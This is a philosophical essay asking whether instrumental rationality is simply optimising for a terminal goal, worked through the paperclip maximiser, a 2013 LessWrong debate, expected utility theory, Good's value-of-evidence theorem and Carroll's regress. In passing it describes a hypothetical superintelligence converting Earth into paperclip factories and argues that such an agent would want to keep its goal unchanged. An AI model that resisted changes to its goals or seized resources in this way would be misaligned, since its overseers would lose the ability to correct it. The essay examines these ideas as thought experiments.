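# Is Instrumental Rationality Just Optimising for a Terminal Goal? The Case of the Paperclip Maximiser

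## The paperclip maximiser and the claim in dispute

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent, usually an artificial intelligence, whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment, and many call it Clippy. They normally assume that Clippy is highly intelligent, so it may understand physics, markets and human psychology better than any person does. It uses all of that knowledge to increase the number of paperclips.

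The example dates from about 2003, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published an essay on the ethics of advanced AI. In it, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later founded the discussion forum LessWrong, was using paperclips in much the same way in online debates at the time, and his writing made them a stock example on the forum. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) discussed the paperclip maximiser alongside two equally odd machines, one that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi for ever.

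Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted to show that a powerful AI need not share human aims. Clippy's odd goal also makes it a good test of what people mean when they call someone rational, which is a much older question. If a man schemes brilliantly for money, we might call him rational partly because money is worth having. Clippy's goal removes that complication. Clippy could be as rational as anything can be if rationality is only skill at getting what one wants, but it probably falls short if rationality also requires some sense of what is worth wanting.

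### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal, which many writers call a final goal or an end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it expects this to help achieve a terminal goal. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky remarks that people rarely drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know the chocolate is gone. The drive mattered to them only as a way to get the chocolate. He adds that people who handle this well in daily life often get confused when they discuss means and ends in the abstract.

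On LessWrong, somebody ran a comic account in character as a paperclip maximiser named Clippy. In *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, Clippy asked to exchange forum points for US dollars, and another user responded by buying a few paperclips on the account's behalf. Dollars would be purely instrumental for a paperclip maximiser, so the user directly provided what Clippy would have wanted the money for. Terminal and instrumental goals are harder to separate in humans. Many people want to be healthy both for its own sake and because illness gets in the way of everything else.

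According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Whether those ends are good is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality bears on it.

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known statement of the view that an agent like Clippy is possible. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean something more. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future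 Tuesdays. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and asks us only to accept that such a man might plan impeccably. The orthogonality thesis therefore allows for Clippy's intelligence but leaves open whether Clippy is rational in any fuller sense.

### The 2013 exchange

That open question came up in 2013 in the LessWrong comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the theory of rational choice by Luke Muehlhauser and a user called crazy88. In one of its textbook examples, a diner named Jane chooses between a hamburger and monkfish. David Pearce, a philosopher who writes about the abolition of suffering, objected that a Jane who picks the burger is irrational because she disregards the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He thought a rational agent would weigh everyone's preferences impartially.

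Other readers told him that the forum used the word differently. Instrumental rationality there meant getting what you want and did not cover what you should want. Yudkowsky used the example of paperclips to argue that one could build powerful optimisers that moral truths do not motivate at all.

In another branch of the discussion, Pearce asked about a person who raids his own pension fund. That person ignores the interests of his older self much as a thief ignores those of a stranger. For Pearce, the issue in both cases was which preferences belong in the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers each one. A commenter, IlyaShpitser, answered that the choice of preferences was his own business. He wrote that rationality is "just 'accounting'", a matter of doing the sums and checking whether the number is at its maximum. Pearce replied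 that if rationality were purely mathematical, the route to knowledge would be far easier.

A critic of the accounting view then argued that nobody practises rationality without a preference for it, and that this preference brings others with it, such as a preference for objectivity. The response was that this seemed to rule out Clippy, who looks logically possible, and that it was unclear what was irrational about him, since he is optimising what he cares about.

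The critic answered with a short chain of steps:

1. Clippy cannot optimise without being rational.
2. It cannot be rational without caring about rationality.
3. An agent that cares about rationality thereby cares about objectivity.
4. Seen objectively, neither Clippy nor its paperclips are special.

The critic evidently wanted to conclude that an agent rational enough to be formidable would struggle to keep treating paperclips as the only thing that matters. When someone called this reasoning weird, the critic placed it in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who tried to derive moral requirements from the nature of rational agency.

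A defender of Clippy rejected the second step, saying that Clippy only has to care about what it is trying to optimise for. The critic conceded that Clippy might care about rationality only as a means to "clipping" rather than in itself, but held that it had to care in one of these ways to be optimal. The defender was willing to talk that way, and then made the claim at the centre of the dispute, that optimising for rationality as an instrumental value in the service of some terminal goal X "just is optimizing for X".

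The critic and the defender then argued about objectivity, which the critic defined as basing beliefs on evidence rather than on what one would like to be true. The defender replied that everyone favours objectivity in that sense, but that it turns the fourth step into a false claim about what the evidence shows. Paperclips do differ from everything else in one respect, the defender said, because Clippy desires them. The critic objected that this made them special only to Clippy, which is exactly what people mean by "subjective". The defender answered that Clippy wants paperclips as a brute fact, not because anything distinguishes them.

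Finally, the critic suggested that a truly rational Clippy might not want to stay bound to a goal that is only a blind instinct. The defender thought it would. If Clippy stopped caring about paperclips, there would probably be fewer of them, so an agent that cares about paperclips will want to go on caring. The critic replied that if Clippy cannot foresee which changes to itself would make it lose the goal, and so makes none to be safe, it stays inefficient and threatens nobody. The defender asked why the critic assumed Clippy could not foresee this, and the critic answered that the description of Clippy did not include that ability.

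PrawnOfFate, in *All of PrawnOfFate's Comments + Replies*, made an argument similar to the critic's on the same forum: calling something arbitrary or biased is a value judgement, and such judgements are "built into rationality". PrawnOfFate was also baffled that people kept citing Clippy, since ethics regulates the conduct of agents who live in societies and Clippy is such an exceptional case. One reply in that collection states the opposing view that a machine could believe every true proposition and still carry on making paperclips.

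### A narrow claim and a broad one

The defender's remark can mean two things, and the exchange slides between them.

The narrow claim is that an agent which values rationality only as a means to X does not acquire a second terminal goal alongside X. Suppose Clippy cuts wire and therefore keeps its cutters sharp. It now wants sharp blades, but it would stop wanting them if it lost all interest in paperclips. According to the narrow claim, Clippy values careful reasoning in the same way. The claim does not cover the other possibility the critic mentioned, an agent that cares about rationality for its own sake. That agent would have two terminal goals, and they could conflict.

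The broad claim, or identity claim, is that being instrumentally rational with respect to a goal is the same thing as optimising for that goal. This goes much further than the narrow claim, so someone could accept the narrow claim and reject the broad one. For example, keeping the cutters sharp gives Clippy no second goal, but it is not the same thing as maximising paperclips. The words "just is" suggest the broad claim, although the defender was responding to the critic's talk of an extra value and may have meant only the narrow one. IlyaShpitser's remark about accounting is closer to the broad claim, because it treats rationality as nothing more than maximising a number.

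An identity claim is hard to defend. A single case of one thing without the other refutes it, and even showing that the two always occur together would not prove it, since different things can always occur together. Whether there are any counterexamples here depends on what "instrumentally rational" and "optimising" mean, and people use both expressions in more than one way.

### What the words can mean

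Some philosophers understand instrumental rationality as coherence among an agent's attitudes. The central requirement is means-end coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent violates this requirement if, at a time *t*, it intends to do E, believes that it will do E only if it intends at *t* to do M, and does not intend at *t* to do M.

Each part of that formula is needed. The agent must believe that the means is necessary, because a traveller who intends to reach Alaska but declines to fly may be planning to go by sea. The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt need not intend the pain, though she does need to intend to use her instruments. Finally, the agent must believe that the intention is needed now. A new doctoral student who does not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork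 is not incoherent. Joseph Raz has suggested that, with all these conditions in place, opportunities to be instrumentally incoherent may be quite rare. Clippy would meet the requirement fairly easily. If it intends to fill a warehouse with paperclips and believes that to do so it must now intend to buy wire, it has to intend to buy wire.

Decision theorists usually require more than means-end coherence. For them the instrumentally rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One reply to Pearce described rationality this way, as a procedure that takes a utility function and a picture of the world and returns the actions with the highest expected utility. By this standard, a choice can be irrational even when it is means-end coherent. If Clippy has two machines that could fill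 the warehouse and picks the one more likely to break down, with no advantage to make up for it, its intentions may still be coherent, but it hasn't maximised expected utility.

Rationality can also be understood as success. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of a theory proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. On LessWrong the usual word for this is "winning". Jesse Clifton, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author deny that rational decision-making reduces to winning. The word is also ambiguous, since one can ask which *decision* wins or which *type of agent* wins. The *Decision Theory FAQ* uses this distinction to explain why decision theorists disagree about certain puzzle cases. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows that an agent can be coherent and still fail.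 A woman wants a gin and tonic, believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, and mixes herself a drink, but the bottle holds petrol. Her intentions cohere with her desire and her belief, yet she fails badly by her own standards.

"Optimising" is similarly loose. It can mean a method, in which an agent scores each of its options by how well it serves the goal and takes the one with the highest score. It can also mean an effect on the world, in which case something optimises for paperclips to the extent that it causes more of them to exist. A stamping press in a stationery factory has that effect without comparing any options. Bostrom's neutral term "optimization process" adds a further complication, because he uses it for a possible system that is highly intelligent but so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. Such a system might search and choose very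 well, but it is hard to see how a test of whether its beliefs and intentions cohere would apply to it.

The identity claim has six versions, because instrumental rationality has three readings and optimising has two. Suppose Clippy orders its wire from the supplier with the best record, which is in fact the choice with the highest expected yield of paperclips, but lightning burns down the supplier's warehouse. Clippy chose rationally by the standard of expected utility, and it optimised in the sense of following the method. But it added no paperclips to the world, so it did not optimise in the sense that concerns effects, and it was not rational on the success reading. Rationality and optimising therefore get the same verdict if we pair expected utility with the method, or success with the effect. They get different verdicts if we pair expected utility with the effect, so that version of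 the identity claim is false. The truth of the claim depends on the pairing, and the defender's phrase, "optimizing for X", fits either sense of optimising.

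## How expected utility theory turns a goal into actions

The identity claim looks strongest when rationality and optimising both mean choosing the act with the highest expected utility, because the claim is then true by definition. The expected utility model also explains why an agent with a single goal would gather evidence, avoid wishful thinking and plan ahead. The critic in the 2013 exchange thought these activities needed further values.

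### The model in the 2013 thread

In the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, Yudkowsky replied to Pearce by describing rationality as a procedure with two parts, epistemic and instrumental. Epistemic rationality maps the world. *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, LessWrong's standard statement of its terms, defines it as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Instrumental rationality then takes the map and a utility function and "hands back a set of actions whose expected score is highest". Yudkowsky was willing to call any agent rational if it could build a good enough map and steer towards the outcomes its utility function favoured, even if these were paperclips.

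Yudkowsky argued that building Pearce's impartiality into the word "rational" would narrow the range of agents under discussion without changing how any of them think. A perfect altruist would investigate hypotheses in much the same way as Clippy does. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematics of maximising utility does not require an agent to average over other agents' preferences. Utilitarianism requires something like that, but it is a moral theory rather than a theory of decision like expected utility theory.

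The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives expected utility theory's basic slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". It treats the theory as an account of how people should choose, whereas economists often use it to describe how people do choose. According to the encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality, some see decision theory as containing, or just being, a theory of instrumental rationality. The second view is close to the claim that instrumental rationality is just optimising for a terminal goal.

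### States, acts and outcomes

In expected utility theory, a *state* is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain this afternoon. An *outcome* is something the agent ultimately cares about, such as getting wet on a walk. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, an *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so "go out without an umbrella" leads to getting wet if it rains and to staying dry if it doesn't. The available acts must be alternatives, so that the agent has to choose exactly one.

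The agent also gives each state a probability, which measures how strongly it believes that the state is the real one. The probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

where *u(a, s)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in state *s*, and Σₛ means adding up over all the states.

The formula uses the same P(s) for every act, so it assumes the choice of act does not affect which state is real. The *Decision Theory FAQ* gives an example in which this assumption fails. Someone is thinking of stealing a coat and lists two states, being charged with theft and not being charged. In either state he is better off with the coat, so theft looks like the better act. But stealing the coat makes the charge far more likely, so he has set the problem up badly.

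Suppose Clippy can run one of two machines, A or B. One works properly and will make 1,000 clips, and the other is faulty and will make only 200. Clippy thinks A is 60 per cent likely to be the good one.

| | A is good (0.6) | B is good (0.4) | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1,000 | 200 | 680 |
| Run B | 200 | 1,000 | 520 |

The sum for A is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 = 680, and for B it is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 520, so Clippy runs A. The calculation assumes that Clippy's utility is the number of clips, so each extra clip counts as much as the last. Expected utility theory also allows each extra clip to count for more or less than the last, which would give Clippy a different attitude to risk.

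Some familiar rules of good thinking follow from the formula alone. Yudkowsky's example was the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it. Say Clippy gave up 5,000 clips last year to buy machine B. If we subtract 5,000 from every entry in the table, the expectations become −4,320 and −4,480, and A is still ahead by 160. Clippy needs no separate rule against the sunk cost fallacy, because a loss that is the same for every option cannot affect their ranking.

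The formula also separates means from ends. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a decision system in which they are different types of data, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that doesn't convert one into the other. In its example, someone decides whether to give penicillin to a sick sister. The utility function covers only the outcomes, "sister lives" and "sister dies", so giving the penicillin gets its value from the chance that it saves her. Similarly, running machine A is worth 680 to Clippy, but Clippy's utility function doesn't include machines.

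Clippy doesn't have to do these sums, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Decision Theory*, which treats expected utility as a way of assessing choices. On its account, a rational agent may only act *as if* it were maximising, perhaps without even having the concept. Yudkowsky's description sounds more like a mechanism, with inputs and an output. The difference matters a little for the identity claim, because if optimising means scoring the options, an agent with excellent habits could choose rationally without optimising. The claim is safer if "optimising" just means picking whichever option would score highest given the agent's beliefs.

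### What a test is worth

Before running either machine, Clippy could test them. A perfect test would show which machine is good, so Clippy could make 1,000 clips in either state. Its expected output would rise from 680 clips to 1,000, so the test is worth up to 320 clips. Clippy should run the test if it uses up 100 clips' worth of wire, since the remaining 900 is more than 680, but not if it uses up 350, which would leave only 650.

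Imperfect tests are worth less. A test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever machine is good, raises the expectation to 840, so Clippy should give up to 160 clips for it. A test that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even a result in favour of B would only lower Clippy's confidence in A from 60 per cent to about 55, and Clippy would still run A.

Suppose another agent likes paperclips but also values knowledge for its own sake, and that knowing which machine is good is worth 40 clips to it. It would give up 350 clips for the perfect test, because 650 clips plus the knowledge is worth 690 to it, which is more than 680. Whether an agent values knowledge as a means or as an end therefore affects how many clips it will give up for the test. Clippy, which values knowledge only as a means, will give up clips for the test only if it expects to end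 up with more clips.

### Good's theorem

The example is one case of a general result. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer put in 1957 to people who regarded probability as a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. We are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. His winning has one probability relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to that fact and many others about the race. Ayer's puzzle is why we would obviously rather base our bet on the probability that takes in more evidence, when both are correct as statements of a logical relation.

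A related question is whether a rational agent has to care about evidence for its own sake. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer by proving that if making an observation does not itself reduce utility, the expected utility of observing and then choosing is always at least as high as that of choosing straight away. It is strictly higher if the result might change the choice.

The proof is easy to follow in Clippy's case. Take the perfect test, and multiply each yield by the probability of the test result that goes with it:

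| | Test favours A | Test favours B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Run B | 120 | 400 | 520 |

Without the test, Clippy has to commit itself to a whole row, and the best row adds up to 680. With the test, it can take the best number in each column, which gives 600 + 400 = 1,000. Picking column by column can never do worse than the best row, because taking every number from that row is one of the ways of picking. In general, if *g(k, j)* is the entry for result *k* and act *j*,

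Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best in every column, as with the 55 per cent test, where A is best whatever the result.

Frank Ramsey reached this result before Good. The Cambridge philosopher wrote *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a short note, in the 1920s, but it was not published in a journal until sixty years after his death. Ramsey considered how well an agent can expect to do, given the probability it assigns to some unknown proposition. In the machine example, let *p* be Clippy's probability that A is good. Its best expectation is 1,000 clips when *p* is 0 or 1, because then it is sure which machine to run, and 600 when *p* is 0.5. Plotted against *p*, this expectation forms a V. Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its act continuously, which gives a smooth curve, and he proved that the curve always bends upwards.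 An experiment moves the agent's probability up or down. Because the curve bends upwards, the agent's expectation after the experiment is higher on average than it was before, and the difference is the value of the experiment. A perfect test is therefore worth 400 clips to Clippy when *p* is 0.5, but only 40 when it is already 95 per cent sure of A.

Torsell found another forerunner in the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published two arguments about repeated bets in 1931. The first assumes that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events occur, and concludes that a better-informed bettor will actually win at least as much as a less-informed one. The second drops this assumption and concludes only that the better-informed bettor can *expect* to win at least as much, by her own probabilities. Good's theorem is also about expectations, so a free test can still mislead Clippy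 on a particular day.

### When free information fails to help

Brian Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must be free, and it must not disturb what the agent is trying to find out about or use up the options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello lights the match to check that it is dry, so he can't use it when he needs it. Clippy has the same problem if testing a paperclip machine wears it out.

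The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalising and then choose the best act. Conditionalising means that its new probability for each hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given the evidence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that a worm in his brain will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. If Clippy were a compulsive loser, a perfect test would lead it to run the faulty machine every time and make 200 clips. If it could still make the present choice properly, it should turn down even a free test and run A.

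Wheeler reports a piece of lore among Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, that apparent exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. Many everyday cases do, because looking something up takes time or attention, but the theorem can also fail when learning is free. It fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. The theorem can also fail for agents without exact probabilities. Clippy, for example, might be able to say only that the chance of A being good is between 40 and 70 per cent. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's result does not carry over to imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

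The theorem is otherwise quite robust. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that leaves the agent unsure what it has observed, as when Clippy glimpses a gauge in bad light and becomes fairly confident that the needle is in the red. Skyrms extended it further, to cases where the agent observes nothing and just thinks. The main requirement is that the agent trusts the process. If Clippy supposes that an hour's thought will leave it 90 per cent sure that A is good, then on that supposition it must already regard 90 per cent as the right figure. When Clippy trusts its thinking in this way, an hour of it cannot lower Clippy's expected utility, provided the time spent loses no paperclips.

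### Inquiry and planning without a second goal

These results make a good case for the narrow claim that valuing rationality as a means adds no second terminal goal. The critic's own example is objectivity. Suppose Clippy would like B to be the good machine, perhaps because B is nearer the wire, and convinces itself that A has only a 40 per cent chance of being the good one. It will then run B, which on its actual evidence yields 520 expected clips rather than 680. Losing 160 expected clips is enough to make Clippy want to avoid self-deception, even if it doesn't value honesty for its own sake.

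Good made a similar point about evidence the agent already has. He suggested treating this evidence as a record, so that consulting it counts as an observation. If consulting the record uses almost no resources, the theorem applies, and an agent that wants paperclips has a motive to take all its evidence into account.

Planning works the same way. The plan "test the machines, then run the good one" has two steps, and the first is worth taking only because of what Clippy expects to do at the second. We can also use this reasoning to measure, in clips, the value of one part of Clippy's own rationality. A Clippy that knew it was a compulsive loser would skip a free perfect test and settle for 680 clips. If cured, it could take the test and expect 1,000. The cure is worth up to 320 clips, entirely because of the extra clips Clippy would expect to make.

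An agent could still love truth for its own sake, but careful inquiry is poor evidence that it does. An agent that cares only about paperclips would inquire carefully too, as long as the answers might affect its choices. In Yudkowsky's view, a paperclip maximiser would understand someone's mind as fully as it needed to in order to make paperclips. On this model, it would have no motive to spend resources on understanding more than that.

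### What the model takes as given

The broad claim needs more than this, because the goal is only one of the things that go into the calculation.

Expected utility theory takes the utility function as given. If we replace "clips" in the first table with "patients cured", the numbers and the choice of A stay the same. Yudkowsky wanted this generality, but it also means that we cannot use the theory to judge whether a goal is worth having.

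The formula also takes the probabilities as given. If Clippy had started out 30 per cent confident in A, it would have expected 440 clips from A and 760 from B, and running B would have been just as right by the formula. Yudkowsky also wanted a rational agent's map of the world to be "well-calibrated", which roughly means that things it considers 60 per cent likely happen about 60 per cent of the time, but nothing in EU(a) enforces this. There is also no obvious neutral set of probabilities to start from. The *Decision Theory FAQ* borrows an example about packing an umbrella for a place whose weather you know nothing about. The chance of no rain is a half if you give equal probability to "rain" and "no rain", but a third if you divide the possibilities equally into heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain.

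Someone also has to draw up the list of acts. The test appeared in the example only because we put it there. A Clippy that never thought of testing would run A and expect 680 clips. By the formula, that would be the best act on its list, although an easy way to make more paperclips was available. A good optimiser would probably search for more options, but searching is also an act, and it has to be on the list before the formula can recommend it.

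Finally, expected utility theory includes a rule for choosing, which is to maximise expected utility. The *Decision Theory FAQ* also describes maximin, a rule that some theorists have proposed for cases where the agent has no probabilities. Maximin ranks each act by its worst possible outcome. Suppose a very cautious Clippy follows maximin even though it has probabilities, and someone offers it the perfect test for 350 clips. Without the test, Clippy might end up with 200 clips whichever machine it runs. With the test, it is sure of 650, so it buys the test. The expected utility maximiser refused the same offer, with the same goal, beliefs and options. Most decision theorists would side with the maximiser, and they can support this with arguments from axioms about rational preference. But those arguments need premises besides the desire for paperclips, so the goal alone does not settle which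 of the two Clippys is optimising for it.

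## Whether the agent must also value rationality

Expected utility theory explains why Clippy would reason carefully, but the critic in the 2013 exchange thought that being rational would also undermine its interest in paperclips. To reach that conclusion, the critic's four steps need a fifth, which the critic left unstated:

1. Clippy cannot optimise for paperclips unless it is rational.
2. It cannot be rational unless it cares about rationality.
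3. If it cares about rationality, it cares about objectivity.
4. Objectively, paperclips are not special.
5. An agent that cares about objectivity does not treat something as special if, objectively, it isn't.

If so, a Clippy able to optimise for paperclips would not treat them as special. But treating paperclips as special is what makes it Clippy, so an effective Clippy would be impossible.

The conclusion follows if every phrase keeps the same meaning throughout. But "care about" and "objective" are both ambiguous, and no single choice of meanings makes all five premises plausible.

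### Three ways to care about rationality

A chess player who sees a threat to her queen and moves the queen to safety is using her capacity to reason about chess, perhaps without any opinion on whether clear thinking is good. She may also value good reasoning as a means, and study endgames because she wants to win. Or she may value it for itself, and would rather lose a well-played game than win a sloppy one.

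If caring about rationality only means having the capacity for it and using it, premise 2 is true, but it amounts only to the claim that a rational agent is rational.

Valuing rationality as a means takes an extra step, because Clippy has to think about its own reasoning first. It will then value careful reasoning only as long as it produces more paperclips. Suppose someone offers Clippy a million paperclips to reason badly for a day, and the mistakes would lose it only a thousand. Clippy should accept, though an agent that valued rationality for its own sake might refuse.

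Premise 1 does not support the idea that Clippy must value rationality for its own sake. Some people do value it that way, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI could too, but that AI would not be Clippy.

The critic offers two options, that the agent values rationality in itself or that it values rationality as a means. These leave out the capacity to be rational, which is more basic than either. An agent without this capacity could not acquire it just by coming to value rationality, and a puzzle by Lewis Carroll helps to explain why.

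### Clippy and the Tortoise

In Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He asks why he has to accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Adding a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, doesn't work either, and Achilles could go on adding premises like this for ever.

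The Tortoise already has all the premises he needs. He fails to apply *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", and giving him the rule as another premise doesn't make him apply it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the puzzle about action. Imagine a defective Clippy that never takes the means to its ends:

1. It intends to fill a warehouse with paperclips, and believes that it will do so only if it now intends to buy wire. It doesn't intend to buy wire, and it doesn't give up on the warehouse either.
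2. We persuade it to adopt a further end, which is to do what instrumental rationality requires.
3. It sees that intending to buy wire would also serve this new end.
4. But it never takes the means to its ends, and the new end is just one more of them. It still doesn't intend to buy wire.
5. We give it a third end, that of taking the means to the second, and the same thing happens.

However many ends we add, the warehouse stays empty.

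Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, calls the missing ingredient a "dynamic", meaning something that happens in a mind rather than information the mind stores. He illustrates this with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind might believe that there is a toddler on the train tracks and that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle, and still do nothing. It also needs a process that turns actions labelled "fuzzle" into movement. Proving to it that minds with such a process are more fuzzle would help only if it already had a process for rewriting itself into something more fuzzle.

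One commenter objected that the regress returns, since the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first. The reply was that dynamics do things rather than say things. That seems right, because a process that is already running doesn't need an instruction to run. Another commenter objected that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you have started in the right place. That also seems right, and it limits what the puzzle can show. An agent must have some disposition to act on its ends before it can do anything, but whether that disposition is justified is a separate question.

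The puzzle is also about an agent that completely fails to take the means to its ends, but most failures are partial. A third commenter described seeing the word "aqueduct", knowing that "aqua" is Latin for water, and not noticing the connection. Someone with lapses like that can benefit from the goal of being more rational because he usually takes the means to his ends, so he might start using a checklist, for example. A mostly rational Clippy could improve itself the same way, but the defective Clippy couldn't, because using a checklist is also a means to an end.

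### What philosophers have concluded from the regress

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, starts from reasons for belief. We usually suppose that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, whatever their personal goals. Railton looks for a similar basis for reasons for action, one that doesn't depend on which ends an agent has.

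Railton uses the regress against a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality at all. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks her question shows that she is already committed to instrumental rationality, because she is asking whether being rational would advance her ends, and only someone with that commitment would care. If she suggests that the commitment is one more end, which she could drop, his answer is "No, on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours".

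The sceptic can still agree that instrumental rationality is a capacity she exercises on her ends, rather than one of those ends, and ask why she should exercise it. Wedgwood (2005) pointed out in *Railton on Normativity* that already having the capacity doesn't prevent her from asking this. Railton therefore seems to be right about what kind of thing instrumental rationality is, but the regress doesn't show that anyone ought to have it.

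In *Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives* (2001), James Dreier drew the bolder conclusion that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". According to Jollimore's *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005), Dreier's means/ends rule is that if you desire something and believe that an act will bring it about, you ought to do that act. We normally give someone a reason to believe Q by getting him to believe P and "if P then Q", but this doesn't work on the Tortoise. Dreier argued that we likewise can't give reasons for action to someone who won't draw inferences from ends to means, so accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being open to reasons at all. If he is right, a rational Clippy could never have a reason to stop making paperclips unless stopping served a goal it already had.

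But this doesn't follow. Even if nobody can respond to reasons without being disposed to take means to ends, that only shows what an agent must be like, not which reasons there are. Jollimore made the point with an example about belief. A juror who is hopeless at drawing inferences may still have a reason to believe that the defendant is guilty, because the evidence supports it. If Carroll's original puzzle doesn't restrict our reasons for belief to those we would reach by *modus ponens*, it is hard to see why the practical version should restrict our reasons for action to instrumental ones.

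Brunero (2005) argued against both Railton and Dreier and offered a more modest explanation of the regress. In his view, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means, so the commitment can't itself be one of the things combined. Similarly, mixing is what a cook does with the ingredients in a recipe and isn't itself an ingredient. Brunero held that this gives no support to instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists entirely of instrumental rationality. His account seems the best of the three because it explains the regress without using it to settle a dispute about which reasons exist.

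The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard built a regress from facts instead of ends. Suppose it is a fact that we ought to be instrumentally coherent. A sceptic can ask why she ought to apply this fact to her actions, and it won't help to answer with the further fact that she ought to apply it. Korsgaard took this to count against realism, the view that such normative facts exist. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that anyone who asks why she should act as a normative fact requires hasn't fully understood what a normative fact is. Whether or not realism is true, a defective Clippy that came to *believe* it ought to be rational might still fail to buy any wire.

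### How the regress bears on the identity claim

The regress supports the defender of Clippy in holding that Clippy's rationality is not fundamentally a second goal. If it were, it could not explain why Clippy acts on its first goal, because Clippy would already need to be rational to act on the second. The defender's phrase "rationality as an instrumental value" is a little misleading for the same reason, since an agent can act on the value it places on rationality as a means only if it already takes means to its ends.

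However, the disposition to take means isn't part of the goal either. Clippy's goal specifies a state of the world, but not how to get from goals to actions. Adding "and take the necessary means" to the goal would repeat Achilles' mistake. So it seems two agents could have the same goal even if only one is disposed to act on it.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that instrumental rationality is just having a goal. The identity claim survives only because it is about *optimising* for a goal, an activity that includes taking suitable means. This makes the claim less informative than it first sounds, since "optimising" already includes the disposition that makes an agent instrumentally rational.

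Some philosophers think that this allows for further requirements. *Against All Reason?* sets out and criticises a version of their argument, on which the norm of taking the means to one's ends doesn't itself depend on any desire. Once we accept one such norm, the argument goes, we seem to have no principled ground for refusing others, perhaps including impartiality. This answers someone who insists that every requirement on Clippy must come from its love of paperclips. But allowing for a requirement of impartiality falls well short of establishing one. Clippy also needs only the disposition to take means to its ends, and it could have that even if no norm required it to.

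### Following the evidence and being impartial

If objectivity means basing beliefs on evidence, as the critic said, premise 3 is plausible, because an agent that reasons well will generally do that. Premise 4 then means that the evidence doesn't show paperclips to be special. If being special means having a value that every agent would recognise, Clippy can agree with premise 4.

The argument fails at premise 5. Respect for evidence would stop Clippy from believing that paperclips are special in this sense, but it wouldn't stop Clippy from wanting them. A gardener can grow roses because she likes them better than tulips, without believing that any botanical fact makes roses better.

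"Objective" can also mean impartial among goals, so that an agent gives its own goal no more weight than anyone else's. On this reading, premise 5 is true almost by definition, since an agent that cares about being impartial won't favour paperclips just because it wants them. But premise 3 then needs an argument, because it isn't obvious why an agent that cares about reasoning well, in any of the three senses, should care about being impartial.

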